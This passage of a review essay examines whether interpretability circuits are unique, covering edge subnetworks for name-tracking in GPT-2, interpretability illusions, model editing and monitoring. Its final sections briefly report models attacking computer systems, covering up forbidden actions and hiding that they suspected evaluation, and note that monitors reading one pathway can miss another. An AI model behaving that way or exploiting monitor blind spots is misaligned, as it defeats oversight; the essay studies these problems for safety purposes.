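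A and B connect many of the same nodes in different ways. Their node overlap is 64%, but two random subnetworks that each touched about 70% of all nodes, as A and B do, would overlap by 54%. A and B also distribute their edges differently across layers, especially the edges entering the middle MLP blocks, and most of what they share is in the early layers.

### Why B doesn't rescue the model when A is gone

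Chen and colleagues contrast their sheaves with backup heads, which take over only after an ablation. They argue that A and B are both active during normal operation and that each supports the task. If so, we would expect the model to still perform the task without A. With A removed, the model keeps 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges but picks the right name only 46.2% of the time. Removing B instead gives 45.8%.

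One explanation is that B needs some of the 96 edges it shares with A. Another is that edges outside B interfere with it. The complement of A contains about 30,000 such edges, and B has only been shown to work with all of them switched off. Chen and colleagues do not report two simple tests that would help to separate these explanations: running B without the 96 shared edges, and adding those edges back to the complement of A.

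The near-chance scores are also partly a product of the training. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper that introduced sheaves, defines the completeness loss as the cross-entropy between the complement's output and a uniform distribution over the possible answers. The search therefore favours edges whose removal brings the output of the rest of the network close to uniform. A low score for the complement shows that the optimisation worked, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally relies on the chosen edges.

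The experiment shows that the model's weights contain two very different sets of edges that can each do IOI in isolation. Whichever explanation is right, A and B are not independent routes in the intact model that could each work without the other.

### Twenty sheaves for each task

Chen and colleagues got the same result as on IOI when they repeated the experiment on docstring completion and on grammar tasks from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical point. In one task, "Margaret is describing" should continue with "herself" rather than "himself". The sheaves in the penalised pairs had accuracies between 91% and 100%. Chen and colleagues then ran 20 penalised searches for each task and counted the edges that appeared in all 20 sheaves.

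| Task | Overlap of a pair, different seeds only | Overlap of a pair, with penalty | Average edges per sheaf over 20 penalised searches | Edges in all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 18.5% | 4.1% | 929 | 11 |
| BLiMP tasks combined | 26.4% | 5.1% | 759 | 37 |
| Reflexive pronouns, gender | 21.0% | 6.2% | 765 | 15 |
| Reflexive pronouns, number | 21.1% | 5.3% | 621 | 10 |
| Determiner and noun | 22.8% | 5.8% | 431 | 17 |
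| Same, irregular nouns | 19.7% | 6.2% | 384 | 9 |
| Same, with an adjective | 23.5% | 7.5% | 685 | 22 |
| Same, adjective and irregular noun | 25.9% | 6.4% | 786 | 25 |
| Docstring | 21.3% | 11.0% | 1,000 | 18 |

For IOI, the 20 sheaves together use 7,382 edges, and the 11 edges common to all of them make up 0.15% of that total. Chen and colleagues call this ratio the mutual IoU, and because it is so small, they conclude that the searches do not converge on a common core.

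The mutual IoU can't support that conclusion. Adding another sheaf can only shrink the intersection and enlarge the union, so the ratio falls whether or not there is a core. If every sheaf consisted of the same 11 essential edges plus 900 others chosen at random, the union after 20 searches would have about 14,000 edges. The mutual IoU would then be 0.08%, lower than that of the real sheaves, even though every sheaf contained the whole core.

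The count of 11 is more informative. If the searches had picked edges at random, the expected number common to all 20 would be around $10^{-26}$. The count also seems to have levelled off, since it had fallen to 11 by the sixteenth search and the last four searches removed none. Without the penalty, it was still falling slowly when it reached 20. The searches also reused other edges. Random selection would have spread the 20 sheaves over about 14,300 edges, roughly twice as many as they used.

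Most importantly, the 11 edges score over 90% on the task with everything else set to zero, while their complement stays near chance. The other 900 or so edges in a typical sheaf therefore raise accuracy by less than ten percentage points, and the complement fails even when it keeps them. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra edges may be noise, and that the intersection may consist of "highly robust or essentially indispensable components".

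That closely resembles a core. A and B could differ mainly in edges that hardly matter, and running their 96 shared edges alone would show whether they do. Chen and colleagues report the accuracy of the common edges only for IOI, so the question is open for the other tasks.

### A path of three edges

The 11 edges have only 2,048 subsets, so Chen and colleagues could test every one to find the smallest that still worked. They found a single path of three edges, which runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. (The value input determines what a head copies, while the query and key inputs determine where it attends.) This path scores 86.7% on IOI.

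Head 7 in layer 10 is a surprising head to find there because it is one of the two negative name movers, which lower the logit of the correct name in the intact model. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied what the head does on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. On IOI sentences, the name movers predict the correct name, so the head suppresses that name.

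McDougall and colleagues also used the weights to calculate the head's output when it attends to one token and reads that token through the first MLP block, which is the same route as the three-edge sheaf. For 84.7% of GPT-2's vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten tokens whose logits fell most.

That suggests how the sheaf works, although Chen and colleagues don't test it. Nothing reaches the head's query and key inputs, so its attention scores are the same at every position and it averages over the whole sentence. Suppose the sentence has $n$ tokens, and full attention to a name would lower that name's logit by $s$. The repeated name occurs twice and the other name once, which gives

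$$\text{logit difference} = -\frac{s}{n} - \left(-\frac{2s}{n}\right) = \frac{s}{n}$$

in favour of the right name. The sheaf would simply reject whichever name occurs more often. It would go wrong when the head suppresses the right name more than twice as strongly as the repeated one, which might account for some of the 13% of sentences it misses.

If this explanation is correct, the smallest sheaf solves IOI by a method that the full model hardly uses, through a head that normally hinders the task. Adding a second mention of the right name, as Wang and colleagues did, would test this. Both names would then occur twice, so the sheaf should fall to around chance, while the full model still ranks the right name above the other 77% of the time.

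### Removing one edge, two or three

Chen and colleagues then removed the three edges from the otherwise intact model.

| Edges removed | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| all three | 31.2% |

They conclude that no edge is individually indispensable, and the figures show this for the full model. It can't be true of the three-edge sheaf by itself, because cutting any one of its edges disconnects the input from the output, and the answer then can't depend on the names.

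Cutting one of these edges does almost no damage, but cutting two does as much as cutting all three. This pattern is hard to explain, because if the edges mattered only as a path, cutting one would do as much damage as cutting all three. The 31% result is also below chance, since the model prefers the wrong name in more than two-thirds of sentences.

All three pairs of edges do similar amounts of damage, within 0.3 points of one another, which suggests that the edges' other roles don't explain it. The first edge also feeds the MLP block whose output nearly every later component reads, and the last carries everything the head writes to the output, whatever its source. If these roles caused the damage, one would expect it to differ more between pairs.

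Each removal could also do partial damage that accuracy doesn't measure. If the model starts with a logit difference of 3 and each removal subtracts 2, it still answers correctly after the first removal but fails after the second. This would explain the sudden drop, but a third removal should then spoil still more sentences, and it spoils almost none. It is also possible that the masks were applied incorrectly. The average logit difference after each removal would help to decide between these explanations. Until someone reports it, the table is weak evidence for any claim about whether a subnetwork is indispensable.

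As a group, the three edges seem hard to do without. When they were removed from the IOI sheaves already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When Chen and colleagues barred DiscoGP from using them, it found no sheaf with an accuracy above 80%.

### Splitting the task in two

They reply that the group matters only because IOI combines two tasks. They separated the sentences by name order, ABBA or BABA, and searched each half, excluding the three edges. Both searches found sheaves that performed well with under 3.5% of the edges.

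But splitting the task also makes it easier, because the answer is always the first name in ABBA sentences and the second in BABA sentences. A sheaf for one half could succeed by copying the name in a fixed position, without identifying the repeated name. That rule would fail on the mixture, where the search without the three edges failed.

The circuits that Franco and colleagues traced for single prompts also split by name order, which is some independent evidence that GPT-2 small handles the two orders differently. Running the ABBA sheaf on BABA sentences would help show what the sheaf learned. If it learned a position, it would choose the wrong name nearly every time, but if it detects repetition, it would still do well.

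### Is optimising a mask a kind of training?

The three-edge path raises a broader worry that finding sheaves A and B may reveal more about the flexibility of masks than about GPT-2. Gradient descent adjusted some 32,500 numbers until the masked network gave the right answers, a process that can fairly be called training. Selection alone can create an ability, as it did in the random networks of Ramanujan and colleagues.

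The loss makes this worry worse. Yu and colleagues train the mask to reproduce the full model's top answer. Chen and colleagues keep only IOI sentences that the model gets right, so on their data its top answer is always correct. The fidelity loss is then the same as the loss for teaching the task from scratch, and it contains no information about how or how confidently GPT-2 chooses the name.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes the natural control, which is to repeat the search on a network with random weights and see whether it still finds a subnetwork. Chen and colleagues report no such control. This is some cause for concern, because Conmy and colleagues found that a learned mask made progress on reset networks when it replaced what it removed with zeros, as sheaves do.

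Sheaves would probably do worse in a random network. A mask over edges allows far fewer choices than a mask over millions of individual weights. If the explanation above is right, the three-edge path also depends on something GPT-2 learned, because a random head would have no tendency to suppress the tokens it attends to. So besides finding a subnetwork or creating one, a mask can take parts that training produced for one purpose and use them for another.

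A random-weight control wouldn't detect that kind of repurposing, but the half-mask test that Csordás and colleagues used on small networks might. This would mean applying sheaf A's mask only to the early layers and leaving the later ones intact. If the later layers could still use the masked layers' output, the sheaf would probably be computing something close to what the model normally computes.

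### What other search methods find

Chen and colleagues also looked for variation in three older methods. They ran ACDC on IOI with a fixed threshold and changed only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. When removed edges took their values from another input, the circuits had 353 edges on average, and 174 edges (about half the average) appeared in every run. When removed edges were set to zero, the circuits had 2,195 edges on average, and 302 (14%) appeared in every run. The order clearly mattered in both cases, but it mattered more when removed edges were set to zero.

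EAP has no random element, so they varied the names in the sentences, which shouldn't affect how the model does the task. The circuits changed, and they overlapped less when more edges were kept, which suggests that the highest-ranked edges are the most stable. The circuits also performed rather poorly on IOI, so their differences are better evidence about EAP than about alternative mechanisms.

The most revealing comparison uses Edge Pruning, which learns a mask but normally trains it to match the model's whole output distribution. Chen and colleagues ran it with this usual objective and several random seeds, then again with a loss that rewards only the right answer. They couldn't add the overlap penalty because of how Edge Pruning controls sparsity.

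| Task | What the mask must match | Lowest overlap between two runs | Edges in every run | Average edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | right answer | 0.064 | 35 | 320 | 98.7% |
| IOI | full output | 0.340 | 226 | 499 | 97.0% |
| Docstring | right answer | 0.109 | 329 | 1,749 | 99.8% |
| Docstring | full output | 0.344 | 1,570 | 3,428 | 88.3% |

The difference on IOI probably comes from the number of constraints each loss imposes. Many sets of edges can reproduce the right answer, which is one fact about each sentence, but a mask that matches the full list of 50,257 output probabilities can vary much less. This is consistent with the counting argument, which guarantees alternatives only when the researcher records few numbers. Circuit size doesn't explain the difference, since random circuits that small would overlap by less than 1% under either loss.

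Chen and colleagues treat the higher agreement as misleading. They think matching the full output makes the search keep edges that maintain the model's general predictions, and that these edges recur even though they have little to do with IOI. Yu and colleagues similarly argue against full-output matching because a circuit shouldn't be penalized for changes in behaviour unrelated to its task. The docstring result gives them some support, since the full-output circuits are twice as large and noticeably less accurate.

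But a loss based only on the right answer doesn't distinguish a subnetwork that works the way the model does from one that reaches the same name by counting. That loss suits someone who wants to know what GPT-2 can be pruned down to, but anyone studying how GPT-2 does IOI has good reason to require more than the right answer. With that stricter requirement, the circuits vary considerably less, though they are still far from identical.

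### The clash over a shared core

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* seems to contradict this, because the edges that appeared in at least three of its five conditions did the copying task about as well as the full circuits in every Pythia model except the smallest. The two papers share an author, Jingcheng Niu, who also helped develop DiscoGP.

The two studies disagree partly because they define "core" edges differently. The Pythia study requires an edge to appear in at least three of five circuits, while Chen and colleagues require it to appear in all 20. An edge that each search selects with a probability of 80% has a 94% chance of meeting the first definition, but only about a 1% chance of meeting the second. If we apply the strict definition to both studies, the results are the opposite of the headline findings. The edges common to all five conditions keep just 14% of the circuit's accuracy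 in the largest Pythia model, while the 11 edges common to all 20 IOI sheaves score over 90%.

The model family isn't the main cause. Chen and colleagues repeated their 20 searches on Pythia-160M, one of the models in the copying study, and only 39 edges appeared in all 20 IOI sheaves, though those sheaves were less accurate, averaging 80%. Several differences in method remain as possible causes.

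| Choice | Copying study in Pythia | Sheaf study | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | full output | right answer | Edge Pruning's lowest overlap on IOI falls from 0.34 to 0.064 |
| Removed edges | values from a corrupted input | zeros | the share of an ACDC circuit found in every run falls from 49% to 14% |
| Reused edges | no penalty | penalty | overlap of an IOI pair falls from 18.5% to 4.1% |
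| Size of graph for Pythia-160M | 11,467 edges | about 32,500 edges | untested |
| Task | copying a word | IOI, grammar and docstrings | untested |

Every choice in the sheaf study whose effect has been measured lowers the overlap, and the difference in graph size probably does too. Chen and colleagues split each head's input into query, key and value, so two circuits that connect the same pair of heads can count as different if one uses the query and the other the value. Copying may also be the more uniform task, since it has one rule for every prompt, whereas IOI has two name orders that GPT-2 small may treat differently.

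The two studies' results are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. In the Pythia circuits, the edges that vary between conditions are mostly marginal. Ranked by EAP-IG score, 59% to 84% of the edges found in only one condition fell outside the cutoff for a circuit of that size, while edges found in all five conditions were typically well inside it. The 900 extra edges in each IOI sheaf could also be marginal.

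The two papers differ in how much they establish about mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports its claim by moving activations between prompts in the full model, a test that doesn't depend on any circuit. Chen and colleagues compare sheaves A and B by their edges and accuracy, so it is unknown whether the two compute the answer in the same way.

Researchers could answer some of these questions using the existing sheaves, without new searches. Three of five conditions corresponds to 12 of 20 sheaves, so they could run only the edges found in at least 12. If those edges matched the full sheaves, IOI would have a shared core by the Pythia study's definition. Testing A and B on sentences that repeat both names would show whether either does more than count.

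## What this means for explaining, editing and monitoring models

GPT-2 small contains at least two sheaves for IOI that share only 4.1% of their edges. Whether that is a problem depends on what the explanation is for.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

On a pragmatic view, an explanation of a model doesn't have to be unique. It is good if it helps someone predict or control the model's behaviour, or make a decision, and two different explanations can both do that. Méloux and colleagues connect this view with the philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein.

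Others hold that understanding a mechanism means ruling out alternative explanations. On this view, if two accounts put the same calculation in different neurons, someone who has found only one of them doesn't yet know how the network works. Méloux and colleagues think the demand for a single explanation is partly psychological, because people like coherent stories and dislike open questions. They argue that choosing the sparsest circuit isn't enough to meet this demand, because one extra node is a poor reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. They suggest a stricter form of causal abstraction, in which an explanation has to account for every state of the network and give a causal reason for leaving out any component.

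A third option is to treat the whole class of equivalent subnetworks as the answer. This is like settling for the sum $a + b$ in the model $y = (a + b)x$. In the three-connection network, the six subsets that score above 1 are those that keep A or B. This rule is unique, although the smallest subnetwork isn't, and it shows that disabling the network requires removing both A and B. But nobody can list the whole class for a large model, so researchers can only sample it or prove things about it.

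Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations. For a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, the Lagrangian formulation uses position and velocity, while the Hamiltonian uses position and momentum $p$:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}m\dot{x}^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2, \qquad H = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$$

Two explanations of how a mass moves on a spring can both lead to the same equation, $m\ddot{x} = -kx$, so measuring the motion gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Philosophers call this contrastive underdetermination, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations of neural networks may have the same problem.

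The comparison is imperfect because physicists can translate between the two formulations with $p = m\dot{x}$, but nobody has a translation between the two IOI sheaves. Subnetworks that behave the same way on a task can also behave differently on other inputs, as Drori's sparse circuits did when both names had the same gender, so a further experiment may distinguish them. "A is sufficient" and "B is sufficient" can both be true, and a conflict arises when someone claims that the model normally uses A.

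### A dispute over illusions

In 2023 and 2024, researchers argued about distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that looks for the directions in a network's activations that hold a variable of some algorithm. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argued that patching such a direction can change the output as expected even if the direction plays no part in the model's normal computation. The paper called this an interpretability illusion.

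A small example shows how it can happen. Suppose each input has a feature $f$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and the network should answer "yes" when $f = +1$. Inside the network are three numbers:

$$a = f, \qquad b = 0, \qquad c = 0.4f$$

The network answers "yes" if $b + c > 0$. Nothing in the network uses $a$. Changing $b$ would affect the answer, but $b$ is a dormant pathway: it is always 0 on normal inputs, so $c$ alone determines the answer there.

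Now take the direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ in the plane of $a$ and $b$, and patch it from an input with $f = +1$ into one with $f = -1$. The patch adds

$$vv^{\top}\big[(1,0) - (-1,0)\big] = (1,1)$$

so $b$ rises from 0 to 1. The sum $b + c$ is now $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$, and the network answers "yes". Patching $a$ alone or $b$ alone would have changed nothing.

The direction passes other tests too. Its value is $f/\sqrt{2}$, so it tracks the feature perfectly. Removing it from the activations sets $b$ to $-f/2$, which makes $b + c = -0.1f$ and every answer wrong. Someone who ran all these tests could easily and wrongly conclude that the network uses $v$ to find the answer.

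Makelov and colleagues reported illusions in IOI and in factual recall. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under this definition, and that the practical examples came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's group also argued that an explanation from DAS still allows prediction and manipulation. Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute resolved once the goals are clear.

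In the example, $v$ works well for flipping the answer. Whether the network normally computes its answer from $v$ is a separate factual question, which a researcher could answer by checking whether $b$ ever varies on normal inputs.

### What a claim about a circuit can assert

"This circuit does the task" can mean several things, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
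|---|---|
| These parts can do the task when the rest take stated values | a test of the circuit on new examples |
| The model needs at least one of these parts | a removal that breaks the task, with controls for general damage |
| The model used these parts on this input | interventions that keep activations in their normal range and hold backups fixed |
| The model follows this strategy | correct predictions about new kinds of input |
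| No other subnetwork can do the task | a complete list or a proof |

Most published circuits support the first claim and some support the second, but the usual wording suggests the last. Méloux and colleagues collected phrases such as "the curve circuit" and "discover the circuit" from well-known papers. Wording such as "a circuit for IOI" would be more accurate.

Choosing better units might make explanations less arbitrary. Writing for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* for using individual neurons as the units. If networks generally relied on superposition, they could pack concepts into neurons in many almost equally good ways, so any one neuron would reveal little. Researchers would first have to train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

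Cammarata thinks the field misread the evidence that individual neurons are hard to interpret. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, seemed interpretable, and Cammarata attributes this to architectural problems and weak tools. In a model with the same size and training data but later architectural improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B found one main role for roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation) and no clear role for only 2% to 4%. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that these percentages depend on what counts as one role.

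Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, give Goodfire's measurements for a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B:

- Neurons are sparse. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.
- They have few roles. Most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the others.
- Short descriptions predict what they do. Given only a description, a judge model could tell text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating the neuron's strong activations from the description recovered 73% of the damage that a simulation could have restored after ablation.

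Work from outside Goodfire also supports this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

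If neurons are the right units, researchers no longer have to choose between many possible sets of learned features. But even when a neuron is easy to interpret, other parts of the model can sometimes do the same job. In a Goodfire demonstration that Yavuz describes, Qwen3-32B answered a *Lion King* riddle with "Scar". Removing 18 neurons related to the film changed the answer to "Simba" but left "Scar" with a probability of 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers instead left "Scar" with a probability of 0.91.

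This is good evidence that the group matters. Yavuz points out that the public write-up doesn't explain how Goodfire chose the group's size or what smaller groups would do. Yavuz did not test those 18 neurons, but in smaller models, separate groups of neurons could often change an answer on their own. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that a fixed list of neurons may also cover little of a task.

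### Editing one place

Many editing methods start by locating a behaviour and then change the model there. The best-known is ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject of a factual prompt, restored one internal state at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered. Restoring the MLP blocks in the middle layers had a particularly large effect, so they edited one of those blocks.

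ROME treats the block's output matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value for each key. To store a new value $v_*$ under the subject's key $k_*$, it changes the matrix to

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where $C$ summarises how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying by $k_*$ gives $W'k_* = v_*$, as intended. Any key $k$ for which $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k = 0$ still returns its old value.

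In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a fact in a model helps to edit it. They found that edits could succeed in layers other than those where causal tracing located the fact. When replacing an old fact with a new one, the tracing results gave no insight into which layer would be best to edit. In one variant of the editing problem, the tracing results were somewhat related to success, but the choice of layer predicted it far better.

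One possible explanation, from Makelov and colleagues, is that a ROME edit can work through a dormant pathway, as patching $v$ did in the example. If so, a successful edit shows that a change at that location can make the model output a new fact, but not that the model previously retrieved the old fact from there.

An edit can override an answer by changing one place with enough influence on the output. But to delete the ability to give that answer, it has to disable every subnetwork that can produce it. This means removing a blocking set, such as A and B together in the three-connection network.

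Newer results suggest that facts are seldom located in one place in a model. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so people could still interpret how the model represented it. A single neuron can also contribute to several facts. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes "John" both when the answer is the Gospel writer and when it is the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Removing this neuron to weaken the first answer could also weaken the second.

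Editing larger units of a model is more likely to cause side effects. Li and Subramani question how far circuits of whole components can support targeted interventions, because these circuits are barely specific to their tasks. Circuits of individual neurons are a better starting point for an edit, provided that someone checks for side effects and for other routes to the same behaviour.

### Monitoring without a mechanism

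Monitoring is easier because it only requires a signal that reliably accompanies the behaviour, even if that signal causes nothing. In the example of the illusion, a monitor that reads $a$ would track the feature perfectly, even though the rest of the network doesn't use $a$.

If either of two pathways can produce a behaviour, a monitor that reads only the first will miss the cases that use only the second. To catch both, the monitor has to cover a blocking set, which includes at least one component from every pathway, or read a later point where the pathways meet.

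In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, with no further training. These detectors generally beat keyword and similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Such a classifier can work well even without an explanation of how the model produces or processes the text.

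Natural language autoencoders turn a model's activations into readable text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret, but they helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release by revealing cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The researchers checked the findings with independent methods, which is important when the mechanism behind a signal is unknown.

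A signal can also stop tracking the behaviour when the inputs or the model change. Knowing the mechanism could help predict when that will happen. If the mechanism is unknown, the monitor needs regular testing on new kinds of input and after each round of training.

Removing one subnetwork is a poor substitute for monitoring, because a backup may take over, as in the IOI circuit, or another route may become active on untested inputs. Training a model to forget has a similar weakness. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The methods that generalised seemed to work somewhat like a backdoor, a trained response that certain inputs trigger. A low test score after such training is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. A stronger test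 would also try to recover the knowledge with different prompts or further training.

### The shift towards nearer-term tools

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards work of this kind. It used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) announced that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

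Lindsey gives several reasons. Safety teams need help now to understand misaligned behaviour and catch it during training and deployment. Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to that. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text has worked well enough for Anthropic to build production monitors on it. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

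These reasons concern urgency and practicality. They would apply even if every task had a unique circuit, so the shift isn't evidence about uniqueness.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) described a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly and measuring progress by experiment. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cited Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple activation steering had worked better than more complex methods.

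*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal. It argues that steady improvement on well-designed metrics could produce an interpretable GPT-1, and that sparse models connected to existing models by bridges could explain a small part of what those models do. People who pursue this goal have the most reason to care about uniqueness, because they want to understand how the model works, not only how to control it.

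### A reporting standard

Barez and colleagues describe a growing demand for interpretability claims that others can test and reproduce. The studies' recommendations and controls suggest six things to report for functional subnetworks.

1. The exact question. A report should state the task, the units, the replacement values and the output that the subnetwork has to match, since changing any of these can change the answer.
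2. Resampled runs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tentatively suggest at least 100 bootstrap samples, with an average overlap above 0.8 before anyone calls a circuit stable. The error of each circuit belongs beside the overlap, because agreement between circuits that fail the task means little.
3. Overlap against chance. The overlap needs the figure for random subnetworks of the same size beside it. Circuits for other tasks provide a tougher comparison, especially when the units are large.
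4. Transfer tests. Each subnetwork should face new examples, rephrasings and variants of the task, including the data that produced the other subnetworks. If transfer works in only one direction, the report should say so.
5. Matched controls. Random parts should match the subnetwork in number, type and layer. Values from other inputs of the same task show whether the parts carry specific information, and repeating the search on a network with random weights shows whether the method would find something anyway.
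6. A search for alternatives. Researchers can penalise the reuse of edges or, for a small group, test every subset. Yavuz notes that this is cheap for a group of 12 neurons.
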